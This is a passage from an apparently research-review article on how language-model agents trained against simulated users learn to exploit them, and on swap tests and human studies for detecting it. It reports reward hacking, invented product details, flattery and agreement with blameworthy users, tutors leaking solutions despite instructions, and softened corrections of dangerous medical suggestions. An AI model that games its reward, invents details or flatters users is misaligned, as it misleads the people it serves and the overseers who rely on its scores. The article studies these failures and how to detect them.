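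Neither reading explains why the sales pitches and social media posts became less accurate if the inaccuracies won few of the votes. The published examples suggest that the audience prefers specific details and that a small model gets some of them wrong. The untrained model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention the material, and its post about a bombing in Quetta gave no death toll. After training with text feedback, the pitch described soft silicone, which was not in the product description, and the post reported 80 deaths where the article had at least 78. Reporting 80 deaths is unlikely to have attracted more likes than reporting 78 would have. Training doesn't correct these mistakes because the audience never sees the source.

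If this is right, the false details are a side effect of learning to be specific. They could still mislead people, since online shoppers usually can't check a description before they buy. Researchers could test whether the falsehoods themselves persuade by showing people pairs of texts that are identical except for the invented detail. El and Zou's 49 pairs differ in too many other ways to answer this.

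For some uses, the choice between the two interpretations may stop mattering. El and Zou point out that people may increasingly leave their shopping to AI assistants, which would then read the pitches for them. A pitch that exploits a quirk of GPT-4o-mini would work on an assistant running on the same model, and the buyer might never see the pitch.

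## Simulated users that give away answers or reward flattery

The booking, sales and courtroom experiments tested for dishonesty. Developers have also come across exploits while trying to build something useful, such as a tutor or an agent that asks good questions. Their accounts are short, often a few paragraphs in an appendix, but they describe simulated users that nobody had set out to make gameable.

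### A vague question that always paid

The question-asking model that Deng and colleagues trained is separate from the agent that serves the customer. After the agent has used a tool, this model either stays silent or asks the customer one question.

In one example, a customer called Olivia Lopez wants to exchange black size 6 sneakers for grey leather ones in size 10, using a gift card. Under the reward described earlier, the agent scores −0.05 for asking her to confirm the exchange she has already requested, because her answer reveals nothing new. It scores +0.65 for asking how she wants to pay, because her answer contains the gift card number.

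In preliminary runs, the simulated customer had standard instructions to reveal its information gradually. It treated questions like "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" as a cue to disclose the next part of its hidden goal, and training soon taught the agent to ask them repeatedly. Deng and colleagues noticed that the conversations looped unnaturally and that the habit failed in harder tasks, where the agent needed a particular detail. They give no figures for these runs.

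To fix this, they trained with the stricter customer mentioned earlier, which answers vague questions with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked." Its prompt also tells it to reply "Who are you talking to?" if the model outputs the placeholder text from its own instructions instead of a question, presumably because this had happened in some runs.

After training with the strict customer, the model asked 1.3 questions per task, down from 4.2. The agent it assisted completed 17.8% of tasks, compared with 14.9% when the untrained model asked the questions and 15.4% with no questions. For these tests, however, Deng and colleagues went back to the cooperative customer, which rewards vague questions. The tests could therefore have failed to detect a model that still asked vague questions, although this one seems to have stopped, since it asked so few questions. They also published no test score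 for the model that asked only vague questions, so how much the exploit hurts performance is unknown.

### A simulator that named the city

*Training a Generally Curious Agent* (Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a small Llama model trained on ten kinds of puzzle and conversation. In one game, the agent had 20 questions to identify a city. GPT-4o-mini answered them and was told never to name the city unless the agent guessed it.

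In a published example, the agent guessed Santiago de Cuba. GPT-4o-mini replied that this was wrong and that the answer was Camagüey. The agent then repeated that name and remarked on how close it had come.

Another copy of GPT-4o-mini acted as a judge to remove false wins, but it missed this one, possibly because of how it was prompted. In the sample prompt, the judge sees only the agent's latest message and must check whether it names the right city and whether the agent has asked for the name outright. The agent had named the city without asking for it, and the only hint of the leak was its admission that it "didn't quite get it."

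Tajwar and colleagues call this "environment hacking", but the agent had only made an honest wrong guess. The training conversations came from the untrained model, before it had any chance to learn to provoke a leak. The danger came from training on them, which imitated the successful conversations and favoured those with the fewest turns, because a leaked answer can shorten a game.

The researchers read 200 randomly chosen successes from the four tasks in which a language model played the other side, and found this kind of error in three (1.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 4.3%). If the training data had the same error rate, about 160 of the 10,735 conversations the agent learned to imitate from those tasks contained such an error. Nobody tested whether the agent learned anything from these errors.

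GPT-4o-mini also made mistakes that lowered the agent's score, such as treating Kiev and Kyiv as different cities. Tajwar and colleagues never saw the larger GPT-4o make either kind of mistake, but they could not afford to use it throughout.

### Tutors that hand over the solution

A tutor that is rewarded for a student's success can simply tell the student the answer. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina et al., 2025) measures how often this happens. The tutor, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, helps a simulated student with a maths problem for up to 16 turns. The student, played by a Llama model, then attempts the problem several times with the conversation still in its context. The tutor's reward is the share of these attempts that are correct.

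Language-model judges also read the conversation. If any of them finds that the tutor leaked the solution or taught badly, the program subtracts a penalty from the reward. The researchers trained tutors with penalties of different sizes:

| Tutor | Rise in student's solve rate (percentage points) | Conversations with a leaked solution |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| No penalty | 36.2 | 89.5% |
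| Penalty 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Penalty 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Penalty 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| Penalty 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| Penalty 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Without a penalty, the tutor gave away the solution in about nine out of ten conversations, despite instructions not to. Tutors with little or no penalty also broke problems into fragments that left the student almost nothing to work out, such as "2+3=?". The largest penalty nearly eliminated the leaks, and the student still improved almost twice as much as with the untrained tutor. The leak rate does not fall steadily as the penalty grows, so repeating the training would probably give somewhat different figures.

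This is the best-measured of the developers' cases because Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues expected the leaks and, for comparison, trained a tutor with no penalty for them. During testing, a judge from a different model family counted the leaks, so the tutors had not merely learned to satisfy the training judge.

The simulated student takes the test while the answer is still visible. A more realistic student would not solve this problem, since a person who has just heard the answer can repeat it too. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that real learning shows up later, when a student applies it to something new. They trained with only one simulated student and did not test any real students.

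*ClinTutor-R1* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with a tutor that leads groups of simulated medical students through a patient's case. The tutor is supposed to ask questions that help the students reason their way to a diagnosis. In early experiments, when the reward emphasised whether the group reached the right diagnosis, the tutor revealed it prematurely. When the reward emphasised friendliness, the tutor became too agreeable, and sometimes softened or skipped a correction when a student suggested something dangerous. The second behaviour is more worrying outside the simulation, because a real trainee might like such a tutor and repeat the mistake on a ward.

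For the final version, He and colleagues scored teaching method, analysis and medical accuracy separately. They also added a veto that replaces the whole score with −15 if a reply contains a critical failure, however pleasant the reply is. The veto applied to 8–12% of replies early in training and to fewer than 2% later. It also covers other failures, such as badly formatted replies, so these percentages are not the rates of the two exploits. He and colleagues do not report those rates or say how they spotted the exploits.

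### Customers who forget what they came for

Simulated users can also distort training by losing track of their instructions. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (Mehri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulated customer that accepts a refund in store credit although its assigned goal rules this out.

Researchers read about 50 conversations in which small models played the user, and sorted the failures they found. In 33% of the failures, the user mixed up parts of its goal, for instance by returning two items when it should have returned one and exchanged the other. In another 23%, the user contradicted its instructions, for instance by inventing credit card details when it wasn't supposed to have them at hand. In 21%, the user left too early or never ended the conversation. In the rest, the user ran out of turns or fixated on one part of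 its goal. In larger tests, models with up to 72 billion parameters had failure rates of 10–40%.

The effect on an agent depends on how it is scored. Under a database check like τ-bench's, the agent gets zero when the customer takes store credit, because the database ends up in the wrong state, so training discourages a reasonable action. If the score is the customer's satisfaction, the same agent does well and could learn that customers accept whatever is easiest to offer. The booking agents that talked customers out of a purchase exploited a similar weakness. Mehri and colleagues warn that these failures produce misleading rewards, but they did not train an agent on them, so it is still only a prediction that an agent would learn to exploit them.

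Their fix uses a language model to split the goal into parts, check each part after every turn and remind the simulated user of what remains. The reminders alone improved adherence to the goal by up to 5.4 percentage points. Training the simulators to track these parts themselves raised the improvement to as much as 14.1 points.

### Exploits that go unreported

A single conversation is enough to prove that an exploit exists, but it doesn't show how common the exploit is. Of the developers who happened to find a problem, only Tajwar and colleagues counted cases, and they did so in one sample of 200. We also can't tell how many other projects had similar trouble, because a team that fixes its simulator early has little reason to mention the problem in its paper.

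The published cases are also likely to be the conspicuous ones. Anyone who reads the transcripts will notice an agent that keeps asking whether there is anything else, but a phrase that makes one particular simulator reveal slightly more, like the exploits Zeng and colleagues describe in *LOGIGEN*, looks like normal service. A rare exploit may also be missing from the sampled conversations. A paper that reports no exploit is therefore weak evidence that there was none. Nor can the published failures be treated as typical training runs, since they drew attention because something had gone wrong.

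### An emotion score meant to resist exploitation

In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) anticipate the danger and argue that their reward resists it. Their agent, built at the Chinese company Tencent from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, tries to make a troubled friend feel better. The model DeepSeek-V3 plays the friend, who has a persona, a background story and a hidden intention. After each reply from the agent, DeepSeek-V3 reasons about how this person would feel, writes down the person's thoughts and updates an emotion score between 0 and 100. The final score, divided by 100, is the reward.

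Wang and colleagues point out that learned reward models output a number without giving reasons. The emotion score instead comes from fixed reasoning steps that refer to the persona, the conversation and the person's goals, and they call it "deterministic" and "verifiable". They add that the simulated users want different things, so no single trick will please them all.

The point about variety has some merit, although the therapy experiments showed that an agent can learn a separate trick for each type of user. The rest of the argument is weaker. A reward is normally called verifiable when a program can compare an answer with a known solution, as in mathematics, but an invented person's feelings have no known solution. The written thoughts may help a developer understand a strange score, but the training algorithm uses only the score. Determinism may even make the simulator easier to exploit,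 because a phrase that wrongly earns a high score will earn it every time the same situation comes up.

Training raised the agent's score on new scenarios from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 scored by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger Google model. The share of conversations that ended in failure fell from 76% to 9%. But DeepSeek-V3 also played the user in the tests by default, so if the agent had learned to exploit that model's preferences, this would have raised its test score too.

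As evidence that the agent had learned real empathy, Wang and colleagues report that its higher scores did not come simply from writing longer replies, and that its replies contained more praise and "deep empathy" while advice stayed rare. But DeepSeek-V3 classified the replies, and the same model's emotion scores determined which strategies counted as effective. An agent that had learned to flatter would produce much the same results. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the user feels blameless and wants the other person to agree, so the agent does well by agreeing, whether or not the user was at fault.

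Earlier work found that the emotion score correlates with a psychological questionnaire about relationships. This supports using the score to compare models that have not trained on it, but training on it could weaken the correlation, as happened with reward models.

Wang and colleagues also tried a more demanding simulated user, which accepted fewer of the agent's approaches and revealed less about its feelings. The agent trained with the ordinary user scored 59.6 with the demanding one, so its skill did not depend entirely on having an easy user. An agent trained with the demanding user from the start scored only 44.7 with it, perhaps because a small model seldom earned enough reward to learn from.

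### A user who is harder to win over

*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a later set of training and test scenarios, makes the simulated user harder to charm. It keeps two scores for each user, one for negative emotion and one for trust. The user's instructions state that "a single nice line should not cause large drops in anger". One reply can change either score by at most 8 points out of 100, or 10 in extreme cases. Large improvements normally require several good turns beforehand, and a strategy loses its effect after two or three uses.

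These rules stop an agent from using the easiest trick, repeating one soothing sentence, but not from spreading varied flattery over eight turns.

Zhu and colleagues also tested their agents with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a simulated user not used in training. They report results on a scale from −100 to +100, where zero means that the user ends up no better off than at the start. An 8-billion-parameter agent rose from −22.4 to +22.4 with Qwen3-Max, the training simulator, and from −23.7 to +16.6 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so about 90% of the gain carried over. A 32-billion-parameter agent gained 25.3 points with Qwen3-Max but 13.1 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, about half as much, so part of what it learned was apparently specific to Qwen3-Max.

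The smaller agent also improved from 16.3 to 28.7 on the benchmark where the RLVER agent reached 79.2. The comparison is rough because the agents started from different models and *EIBench* covers more kinds of conversation, but the gap suggests that much of the RLVER agent's improvement depended on training with that benchmark's own simulator and type of scenario.

Each simulator also favoured its own model. Among 15 released models, Qwen3-Max ranked third when it played the user and eleventh when DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked second when it played the user and tenth when Qwen3-Max did. Human annotators, who played the user in 4,416 side-by-side comparisons, ranked the two models eighth and ninth. Excluding each simulator's own model, the human ranking correlated fairly well with the simulators' rankings, at 0.82 for Qwen3-Max and 0.70 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The annotators did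 not rate the newly trained agents, so it is unknown whether people would notice the improvement.

The training method used the changes in the user's scores after each turn to identify which replies had helped. Without this information, the 8-billion-parameter agent reached only −4.9. Williams and colleagues had predicted that manipulation would become more effective once training could credit individual turns. The result shows that crediting individual turns makes an agent much better at changing a simulated user's feelings, whether by honest or dishonest means.

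All 15 released models scored below zero in scenarios where a user pressures the agent to break a rule. In one, a customer demands a refund 35 days after buying a product, although the limit is 14 days. The untrained agent kept repeating the policy, and the customer got angrier. The trained agent asked what was wrong, promised to report a missing feature and offered a credit for the wasted time, and the customer calmed down. Zhu and colleagues consider this offer within the policy. However, the final score depends only on the customer's anger and trust, so it would be the same if the credit never arrived.

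## Agents tested on a simulator they were not trained on

A developer who suspects an agent of exploiting its simulated user can test the agent again with a different simulator playing the user. If the agent's success depended on behavior peculiar to the first simulator, its score should fall. This swap test takes computing time but needs no human participants.

In a full swap test, the developer trains one agent on each of several simulators, using the same tasks and training method, and then scores every agent with every simulator. The results form a square table with a row for each simulator used in testing and a column for each one used in training. The developer should compare scores within a row, where all the agents face the same simulated user.

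Comparing one agent's scores across simulators can mislead, because some simulated users are harder to serve than others. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) kept the same GPT-4o agent and changed only the model that played the customer in τ-bench's shop tasks. The agent's success rate differed by nearly nine percentage points between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the customer. An agent could therefore lose that much on a new simulator without having exploited the one it trained on. In *ConvLab-3*, a toolkit for building dialogue systems, Zhu, Geishauser and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a simulator called GenTUS. It succeeded in only 63% of conversations with GenTUS, but in 86% and 89% with two other simulators. None of their other agents did better with GenTUS.

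### Restaurant agents with two kinds of user

The swap test dates from 2005, when *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, by Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues, examined how the choice of simulator affects what an agent learns. It found that an agent trained on a good simulator still did well with poor ones. The test thus began as a way to judge simulators, because a good one should produce agents that also succeed with other users.

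Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues (2018), in *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, applied it to agents that help people find a restaurant. Their first simulator was rule-based. It kept a list of what it still had to say and followed hand-written rules. The second was a small neural network that had learned from 1,609 recorded conversations between real people and a restaurant-finding system. The agent earned 20 points for meeting all of the user's wishes and lost one point per turn. Kreyssig and colleagues trained five agents on each simulator for 4,000 conversations. The average success rates were:

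| Simulator used in the test | Agents trained on the rule-based user | Agents trained on the neural user |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based user | 99.5% | 94.0% |
| Neural user | 45.5% | 96.6% |

Agents trained on the rule-based user lead those trained on the neural user by 5.5 points when tested with the rule-based user, but trail them by 51.1 points when tested with the neural one. A developer who tested each group only with its own simulator would compare 99.5% with 96.6% and choose the first group.

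A single number can summarise how much agents benefit from meeting the simulator they trained on. Write S(A, B) for the success rate with simulator A of agents trained on simulator B. Then

home advantage = ½ × [S(A, A) − S(A, B) + S(B, B) − S(B, A)]

Each difference is taken within one row, so the difficulty of the simulators cancels out. Any general superiority of one group of agents also cancels out, because each group's scores are added once and subtracted once. The home advantage in Kreyssig's table is 28.3 points. For GenTUS and TUS, another simulator in *ConvLab-3*, it is −1.5 points, so agents do not always specialise in the simulator they were trained on.

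An agent can score much higher with the simulator it was trained on without having exploited it. Kreyssig's rule-based user sent the agent its meaning in code, while the neural user wrote sentences that a parser had to interpret. Agents trained on the rule-based user may have had little practice with sentences the parser misread, which would lower their score with the neural user even if they had not learned to exploit the rule-based one.

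The effect of longer training is a stronger sign of possible exploitation. Kreyssig and colleagues also tested agents after 1,000 training conversations. Between 1,000 and 4,000 conversations, agents trained on the neural user raised their success rate with that user from 95.4% to 96.6%, but their success rate with the rule-based user fell from 97.3% to 94.0%, so their failure rate with it more than doubled. All five agents showed this pattern. Agents trained on the rule-based user improved slightly with both simulators. Kreyssig and colleagues suggested that agents might be learning to exploit shortcomings of the neural user, even though it was the simulator built from real people's behaviour.

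They then tried four of the agents with people, in 250 conversations each. The two trained on the neural user succeeded in 93.4% and 91.8% of conversations, and the two trained on the rule-based user in 90.0% and 88.5%. The ranking agrees with the swap test, but the gaps are far smaller. The agent that reached 90.0% with people had managed only 71.5% with the neural user. (The levels are not strictly comparable, because every request that the people made was one the system could meet.)

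Kreyssig and colleagues had picked one agent in each pair for its score with the simulator it had not trained on, and that agent did better with people. Choosing between versions of an agent this way is sensible, but the differences within the pairs are only about 1.5 points and could be due to chance.

Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, extended the test to six simulators and reported that agents usually do best with the simulator they were trained on. In their table, however, the agent trained on a given simulator came first in only three of the six rows.

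### A customer-service agent that got worse with a new customer

Zeng and colleagues, who coined the term "user-simulator hacking" in *LOGIGEN*, tested for it with a modern language-model agent. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on some of their customer-service tasks, with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer. They did two training runs that differed only in the customer's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses its words.

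At temperature T, the model chooses each next word with a probability proportional to p^(1/T), where p is the word's original probability. A temperature of 1.0 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.1, a word that was twice as likely as another becomes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely. This makes the simulated customer so predictable that a trick that works once will keep working.

The agent trained with the more predictable customer, set at 0.1, earned higher rewards and reached them sooner. Zeng and colleagues tested both agents on τ²-bench at intervals during training, with either DeepSeek-V3.2 or OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the customer. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the agent trained at 0.1 kept its high scores to the end. With GPT-4.1, its score on the retail tasks peaked at around step 600 to 700 and then fell sharply. The agent trained at 1.0 held steady or improved with GPT-4.1 and eventually scored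 higher than the agent trained at 0.1.

The higher training reward is weak evidence of exploitation, because the agents being compared faced different customers, and a predictable customer is easier to learn from whether or not the agent exploits it. The later fall in performance with GPT-4.1 is much better evidence, because after step 700 only the agent changed, not the customer. The change hurt the agent's performance considerably with GPT-4.1 but not with DeepSeek-V3.2.

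What the agent learned is less clear. A database check set the reward, so the agent earned nothing just for pleasing the customer. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to phrasings that drew hints from DeepSeek-V3.2, but their analysis includes no example of one. The agent may instead have lost the ability to handle replies it no longer saw in training. Zeng and colleagues also don't mention repeating either run, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

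A developer who ran the swap test only at the end would have seen a poor score without knowing that the agent had been better earlier. Testing at intervals shows when the agent performed best and suggests which version to keep.

The experiment also affects how to read *LOGIGEN*'s main result, a 79.5% success rate on τ²-bench, because DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both the agent's training and its test. The same results table lists GPT-5 at 80.0%, but with GPT-4.1 as the customer, so the two scores are not directly comparable. The main agent trained at temperature 1.0, the setting that held up better, and there is no particular sign that it exploited its customer. Still, it trained without a KL penalty, which would have discouraged it from drifting from its earlier behaviour, so only the length of training limited how far it could specialise.

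### Training on a cheap user and testing on an expensive one

In *UserRL*, Qian and colleagues trained agents with Qwen3-32B as the simulated user and tested them with GPT-4o in that role, because one training run needed roughly four million simulated replies. Training raised a 4-billion-parameter agent's average score across the eight environments from 0.29 to 0.53, above the 0.44 that GPT-4o scored as the agent. If the agent had only learned to exploit quirks of Qwen3-32B, such a large gain with a different simulated user would be hard to explain.

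However, the agents already had some exposure to GPT-4o as a user, because before reinforcement learning they had learned to imitate conversations in which it played both the agent and the user. Part of the gain also comes from an environment with no simulated user, where the agent has to work out a hidden rule about numbers and ordinary program code supplies all the replies. The small agent's score there rose from 0.08 to 0.33.

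Agents trained with GPT-4o as the user generally did better still. This may be because a stronger model is better to train with, or because GPT-4o also played the user in the test. Qian and colleagues consider the match a likely reason but still conclude that stronger simulators can produce more robust agents. Their results cover only tests with GPT-4o as the user. The evidence that a stronger model is better to train with would be much stronger if the agents trained with GPT-4o also did better when Qwen3-32B played the user.

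In a small further test, five computer science PhD students replaced GPT-4o as the user in two guessing games. In the game where the agent had to identify what the user was thinking of, the 4-billion-parameter agent's score rose from 0.61 to 0.78. The students had instructions not to reveal answers, but they sometimes gave hints where GPT-4o would typically have answered yes, no or maybe. The agent was the same in both tests, so its score probably rose because the students were more helpful than GPT-4o, although the usual worry is that simulated users are too generous.

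### What a drop can mean

An agent may do badly with a new simulator because it exploited the old one, or because the old one gave it too little variety to learn from. Shi and colleagues found good evidence of the second problem. Three of their simulators had learned from data what to ask for and when, and three followed an agenda with hand-written rules. Agents trained on the learned simulators succeeded in at most 36% of conversations with the rule-based ones. They also tended to do worse with people than agents trained on the rule-based simulators did.

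The researchers compared the simulators' requests and found that the learned users seldom asked whether anything else was available. Agents trained with them therefore had little practice with that request, which real people do make. These agents had not learned part of their job, rather than having learned to exploit a flaw in the simulator.

In Kreyssig's experiment, by contrast, the learned simulator produced the more adaptable agents. How much of users' behaviour a simulator covers therefore seems to matter more than whether it is learned or rule-based. More recently, Suh and colleagues found the same kind of weakness in language-model assistants, which can score highly with the simulator they trained on but much lower with another type.

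Scores recorded during training can help explain why an agent does poorly with a new simulator. An agent that never met a certain request should do poorly from the start. If it first does well and then declines, while its score with the simulator it was trained on holds or rises, training must have changed something that used to work. Both Kreyssig's agents and *LOGIGEN*'s showed this decline, though forgetting could produce it as well as exploitation.

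It also helps to test the untrained agent with the new simulator. Suppose training raises an agent's success with its own simulator from 40% to 80%, and the trained agent scores 55% with a new one. If the untrained agent also scored 40% with the new simulator, training still helped, but by 15 points rather than 40. If the untrained agent scored 60%, training made it worse with the new simulator.

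The success of the higher temperature in *LOGIGEN* does not settle the question either, because more varied replies would help under both explanations. They make a trick less dependable and also give the agent broader practice.

Reading the conversations is more informative, and it was enough to show that Deng and colleagues' model kept asking vague questions. When the exploit is less obvious, a developer could replace a suspicious phrase with a plain question and rerun the conversation with the training simulator. If the simulated customer then stops revealing its hidden goal unasked, the phrase was causing the disclosure.

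### Why a pass proves little

An agent that exploits its simulated users can also pass the test, because two simulators may share a flaw. For example, no simulated customer can see the reservation system, whichever model plays the customer, so a false booking confirmation may fool them all.

The swap test is therefore good at detecting when an agent exploits quirks of one simulator, but poor at detecting manipulation that would also work on people. A lie that convinces everyone causes no drop in performance, so a good result with a new simulator is not evidence of honesty.

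Simulators also share quirks that people lack. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compared 31 language-model simulators with 451 people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulators gave more information at the start than people did and objected less often when a conversation went wrong. An agent that relied on customers to volunteer details could do well with many simulators and still struggle with people.

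Adding more test simulators helps only if their flaws differ. *MIMESIS*, for instance, tested its agents with nine user models that were not used in their training. Suppose each simulator has a 30% chance of a particular flaw. If the flaws arise independently, the chance that all nine share it is 0.3⁹, or about one in 50,000. If the flaw comes from the way developers train nearly all chat models to be helpful, the chance is close to 30%, and passing all nine tests is little more evidence than passing one. Simulators built in different ways, such as a rule-based one and one trained on real users' messages, make a more demanding test than several chat models with the same prompt.

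### Asking whether the agent can predict the verdict

Another way to look for exploitation is to ask the agent what the simulator will reward. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tried this with simulated institutions instead of simulated users. They trained a Qwen model to write plans that score well under invented or real regulations. Gemini-3-flash served as the simulator, identifying the actions in each plan, estimating their consequences and awarding points.

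The trained model rediscovered many loopholes that real regulators had later closed. But a plan might also score well because its wording misled Gemini, and the score alone doesn't show whether the plan exploited a loophole in the rules or a flaw in the simulator.

Liu and colleagues collected 441 pairs of plans from 32 settings based on real regulations. The two plans in each pair answered the same prompt and came from the same stage of training, but only one had earned points. They showed both plans to the model that writes the plans and asked which one the scoring system would rate higher. They asked about each pair twice, reversing the order the second time.

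The model was right in 53.7% of its 882 answers. It was right 66.0% of the time when the successful plan came first and 41.5% when it came second, so it chose the first plan in about 62% of cases. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model cannot reliably anticipate the simulator, and that its discoveries therefore do not come simply from gaming Gemini's preferences.

The result rules out the possibility that the model knows Gemini's preferences well and can state them when asked. It is weaker evidence against exploitation in general, because a model doesn't need to predict a reward to learn from it. The comparison could also miss a trick that appears in both plans of a pair. For example, if every plan from late in training contained the same misleading phrase, that phrase would not help anyone tell which plan was better.

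In a separate check of the simulator, human annotators read 64 plans along with the actions that Gemini had recorded for each. Two annotators judged every plan. They accepted Gemini's reading as reasonable in 90% of their judgements, and in 86% for plans in which Gemini had recorded at least one action. This makes it unlikely that most of the high scores came from actions that the plans did not contain, though the annotators did not check the estimated consequences or the points. Having a different model score the same plans would test those steps too.

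## Evidence from real people

Testing a model on a second simulator cannot reveal a flaw that both simulators share, so a few research teams have tested trained models with people. They found that some of the skill assistants gain with simulated users is of little use to real people, and that some of the deception also works on them.

### One assistant, four simulated users

In the most carefully controlled of these tests, Suh and colleagues trained copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, changing only the simulated user. They used the same training method and the same two language models to score the conversations, and all the simulators were built on the same 14-billion-parameter model. Three simulators role-played users, one from a plain prompt, one starting with a real person's first message, and one with personas. The fourth was the learned simulator trained on WildChat. Each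 training run used about 100,000 simulated conversations of up to five turns.

The researchers then ran a full swap test. They added a held-out simulator that had learned from later conversations between people and newer chatbots. The scores, out of 100, were:

| Simulator used in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with plain role-play | Trained with real first message | Trained with personas | Trained with learned simulator |
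|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Real first message | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Learned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Held-out learned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the plain role-playing simulator gained 20 points when tested with that simulator but only 12 with the learned one. The assistant trained with the learned simulator gained at least 20 points with all five simulators. It matched the first assistant on the plain role-playing simulator, although it had not trained with it.

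WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 tasks from real WildChat conversations, gave the same ranking. Each task has a checklist of about 11 requirements, and three language models that were not used in training voted on whether a reply met each one. Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people online to compare three of the assistants. Each participant worked on a blog post, a story or a personal statement for at least five turns. At every turn, two anonymous assistants replied side by side. The participant chose the better reply, and the conversation continued from it.

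| Assistant's training | WildBench requirements met | Wins against untrained assistant, WildBench | Wins against untrained assistant, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – | – |
| Plain role-play | 53.6% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Real first message | 56.6% | 59.9% | not tested |
| Personas | 57.7% | 61.3% | not tested |
| Learned simulator | 61.5% | 68.4% | 58.1% |
| Recorded conversations, no simulator | 61.0% | 67.9% | not tested |

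With people, the assistant trained with plain role-play did no better than the untrained one, though the 95% confidence interval for its win rate (46.5% to 54.9%) means training may have helped or hurt slightly. The assistant trained with the learned simulator beat the untrained one in 58.1% of choices (54.3% to 61.8%) and the one trained with plain role-play in 57.3%. These figures count ties as half a win.

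The human test matters because WildBench favours the learned simulator, which had imitated other users from the same collection. But the test covered only writing, which Suh and colleagues chose partly so that participants would not reveal personal information. On WildBench, the two trained assistants differed most in creative writing, by 12.9 percentage points, and did not differ significantly in mathematics or coding. The human test's result may therefore not extend to an agent that changes flight bookings.

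The last row of the table weakens the case for simulation in general. That assistant practised writing single replies to recorded conversations between people and earlier chatbots, and it did about as well on WildBench as the one trained with the learned simulator. WildBench also tests single replies to recorded conversations, which gives this method an advantage. In the swap tests, where the assistant had to hold a whole conversation, it trailed by 0.9 to 2.2 points, a small loss given that this method leaves it no simulated user to exploit.

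### Exploitation or narrow practice

Suh and colleagues suggest that the learned simulator exposed its assistant to a wider range of behaviour, and that the assistants trained with role-play had adapted to a narrow set of habits specific to their simulators. Adapting to those habits could mean exploiting them, but the evidence fits a lack of varied practice better.

With the plain role-playing simulator, the assistant trained on it scored 88.5, and the assistant that had never encountered it scored 88.7. If the first assistant had learned a trick peculiar to that simulator, it should have scored higher than the second. The home advantage between the two assistants, by the formula in the previous section, is 4.7 points, all of which comes from the test with the learned simulator. Both scores may be close to the highest that such small models can reach, which would hide the effect of a modest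 trick. The scoring also left less room for exploitation than in the booking experiment, because separate judges decided the reward.

The way the gap changed during conversations also suggests a lack of practice. Suh and colleagues compared the assistant trained with real first messages with the one trained with the learned simulator. The first assistant fell further behind as conversations grew longer when the learned simulator played the user, but the gap stayed about the same when the role-playing simulator did. Role-playing simulators ask tidy, cooperative follow-up questions and almost never end a conversation, so an assistant trained with them gets little practice with vague or impatient people.

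The judges used in training may explain some of the missing improvement. The swap test changed the simulated user but apparently kept the same two judges. The plain role-play assistant's score with the learned simulator rose from 60.9 to 72.9, yet people saw no improvement, and the new judges on WildBench gave only slightly higher scores. Part of the 12-point gain may therefore come from habits that the training judges happened to score highly. That would still be reward hacking, but it would exploit a flaw in the judges rather than in the simulated user. The tests used different tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive.

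Suh and colleagues warn that an assistant could exploit the learned simulator too, once training has taken the assistant far from the conversations the simulator learned from.

In a follow-up, *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller advantage for learned simulators. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant and tested it on WildBench. It met 28.8% of the requirements before training, 39.8% after training with a role-playing simulator, and 40.6% and 41.1% after training with two kinds of learned simulator, all scored by the same judge. In Suh and colleagues' closest comparison, which used an assistant of the same size and real first messages, the figures were 37.8% for role-play and 42.9% for the learned simulator. Naous and colleagues used smaller simulators and scored every reply instead of the whole conversation,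 and either difference could have affected the results. They didn't test the trained assistants with people, so it is unknown whether the large gain from role-play would have appeared there too.

In 909 conversations that people held and rated themselves, simulated ratings correlated with the real ones at 0.24 to 0.34 for role-playing simulators and 0.38 to 0.40 for learned ones. Simulated satisfaction therefore predicts human satisfaction poorly. It also tends to be too high, which *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* also found in its human τ-bench trials.

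### A shop assistant that misled real buyers

Suh and colleagues measured which replies people preferred, not whether the assistants were honest. In El and Zou's sales test, people liked the trained pitches about as much as simulated customers did, but that test did not measure honesty either. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, come closer to testing whether deception learned from a simulated user works on people.

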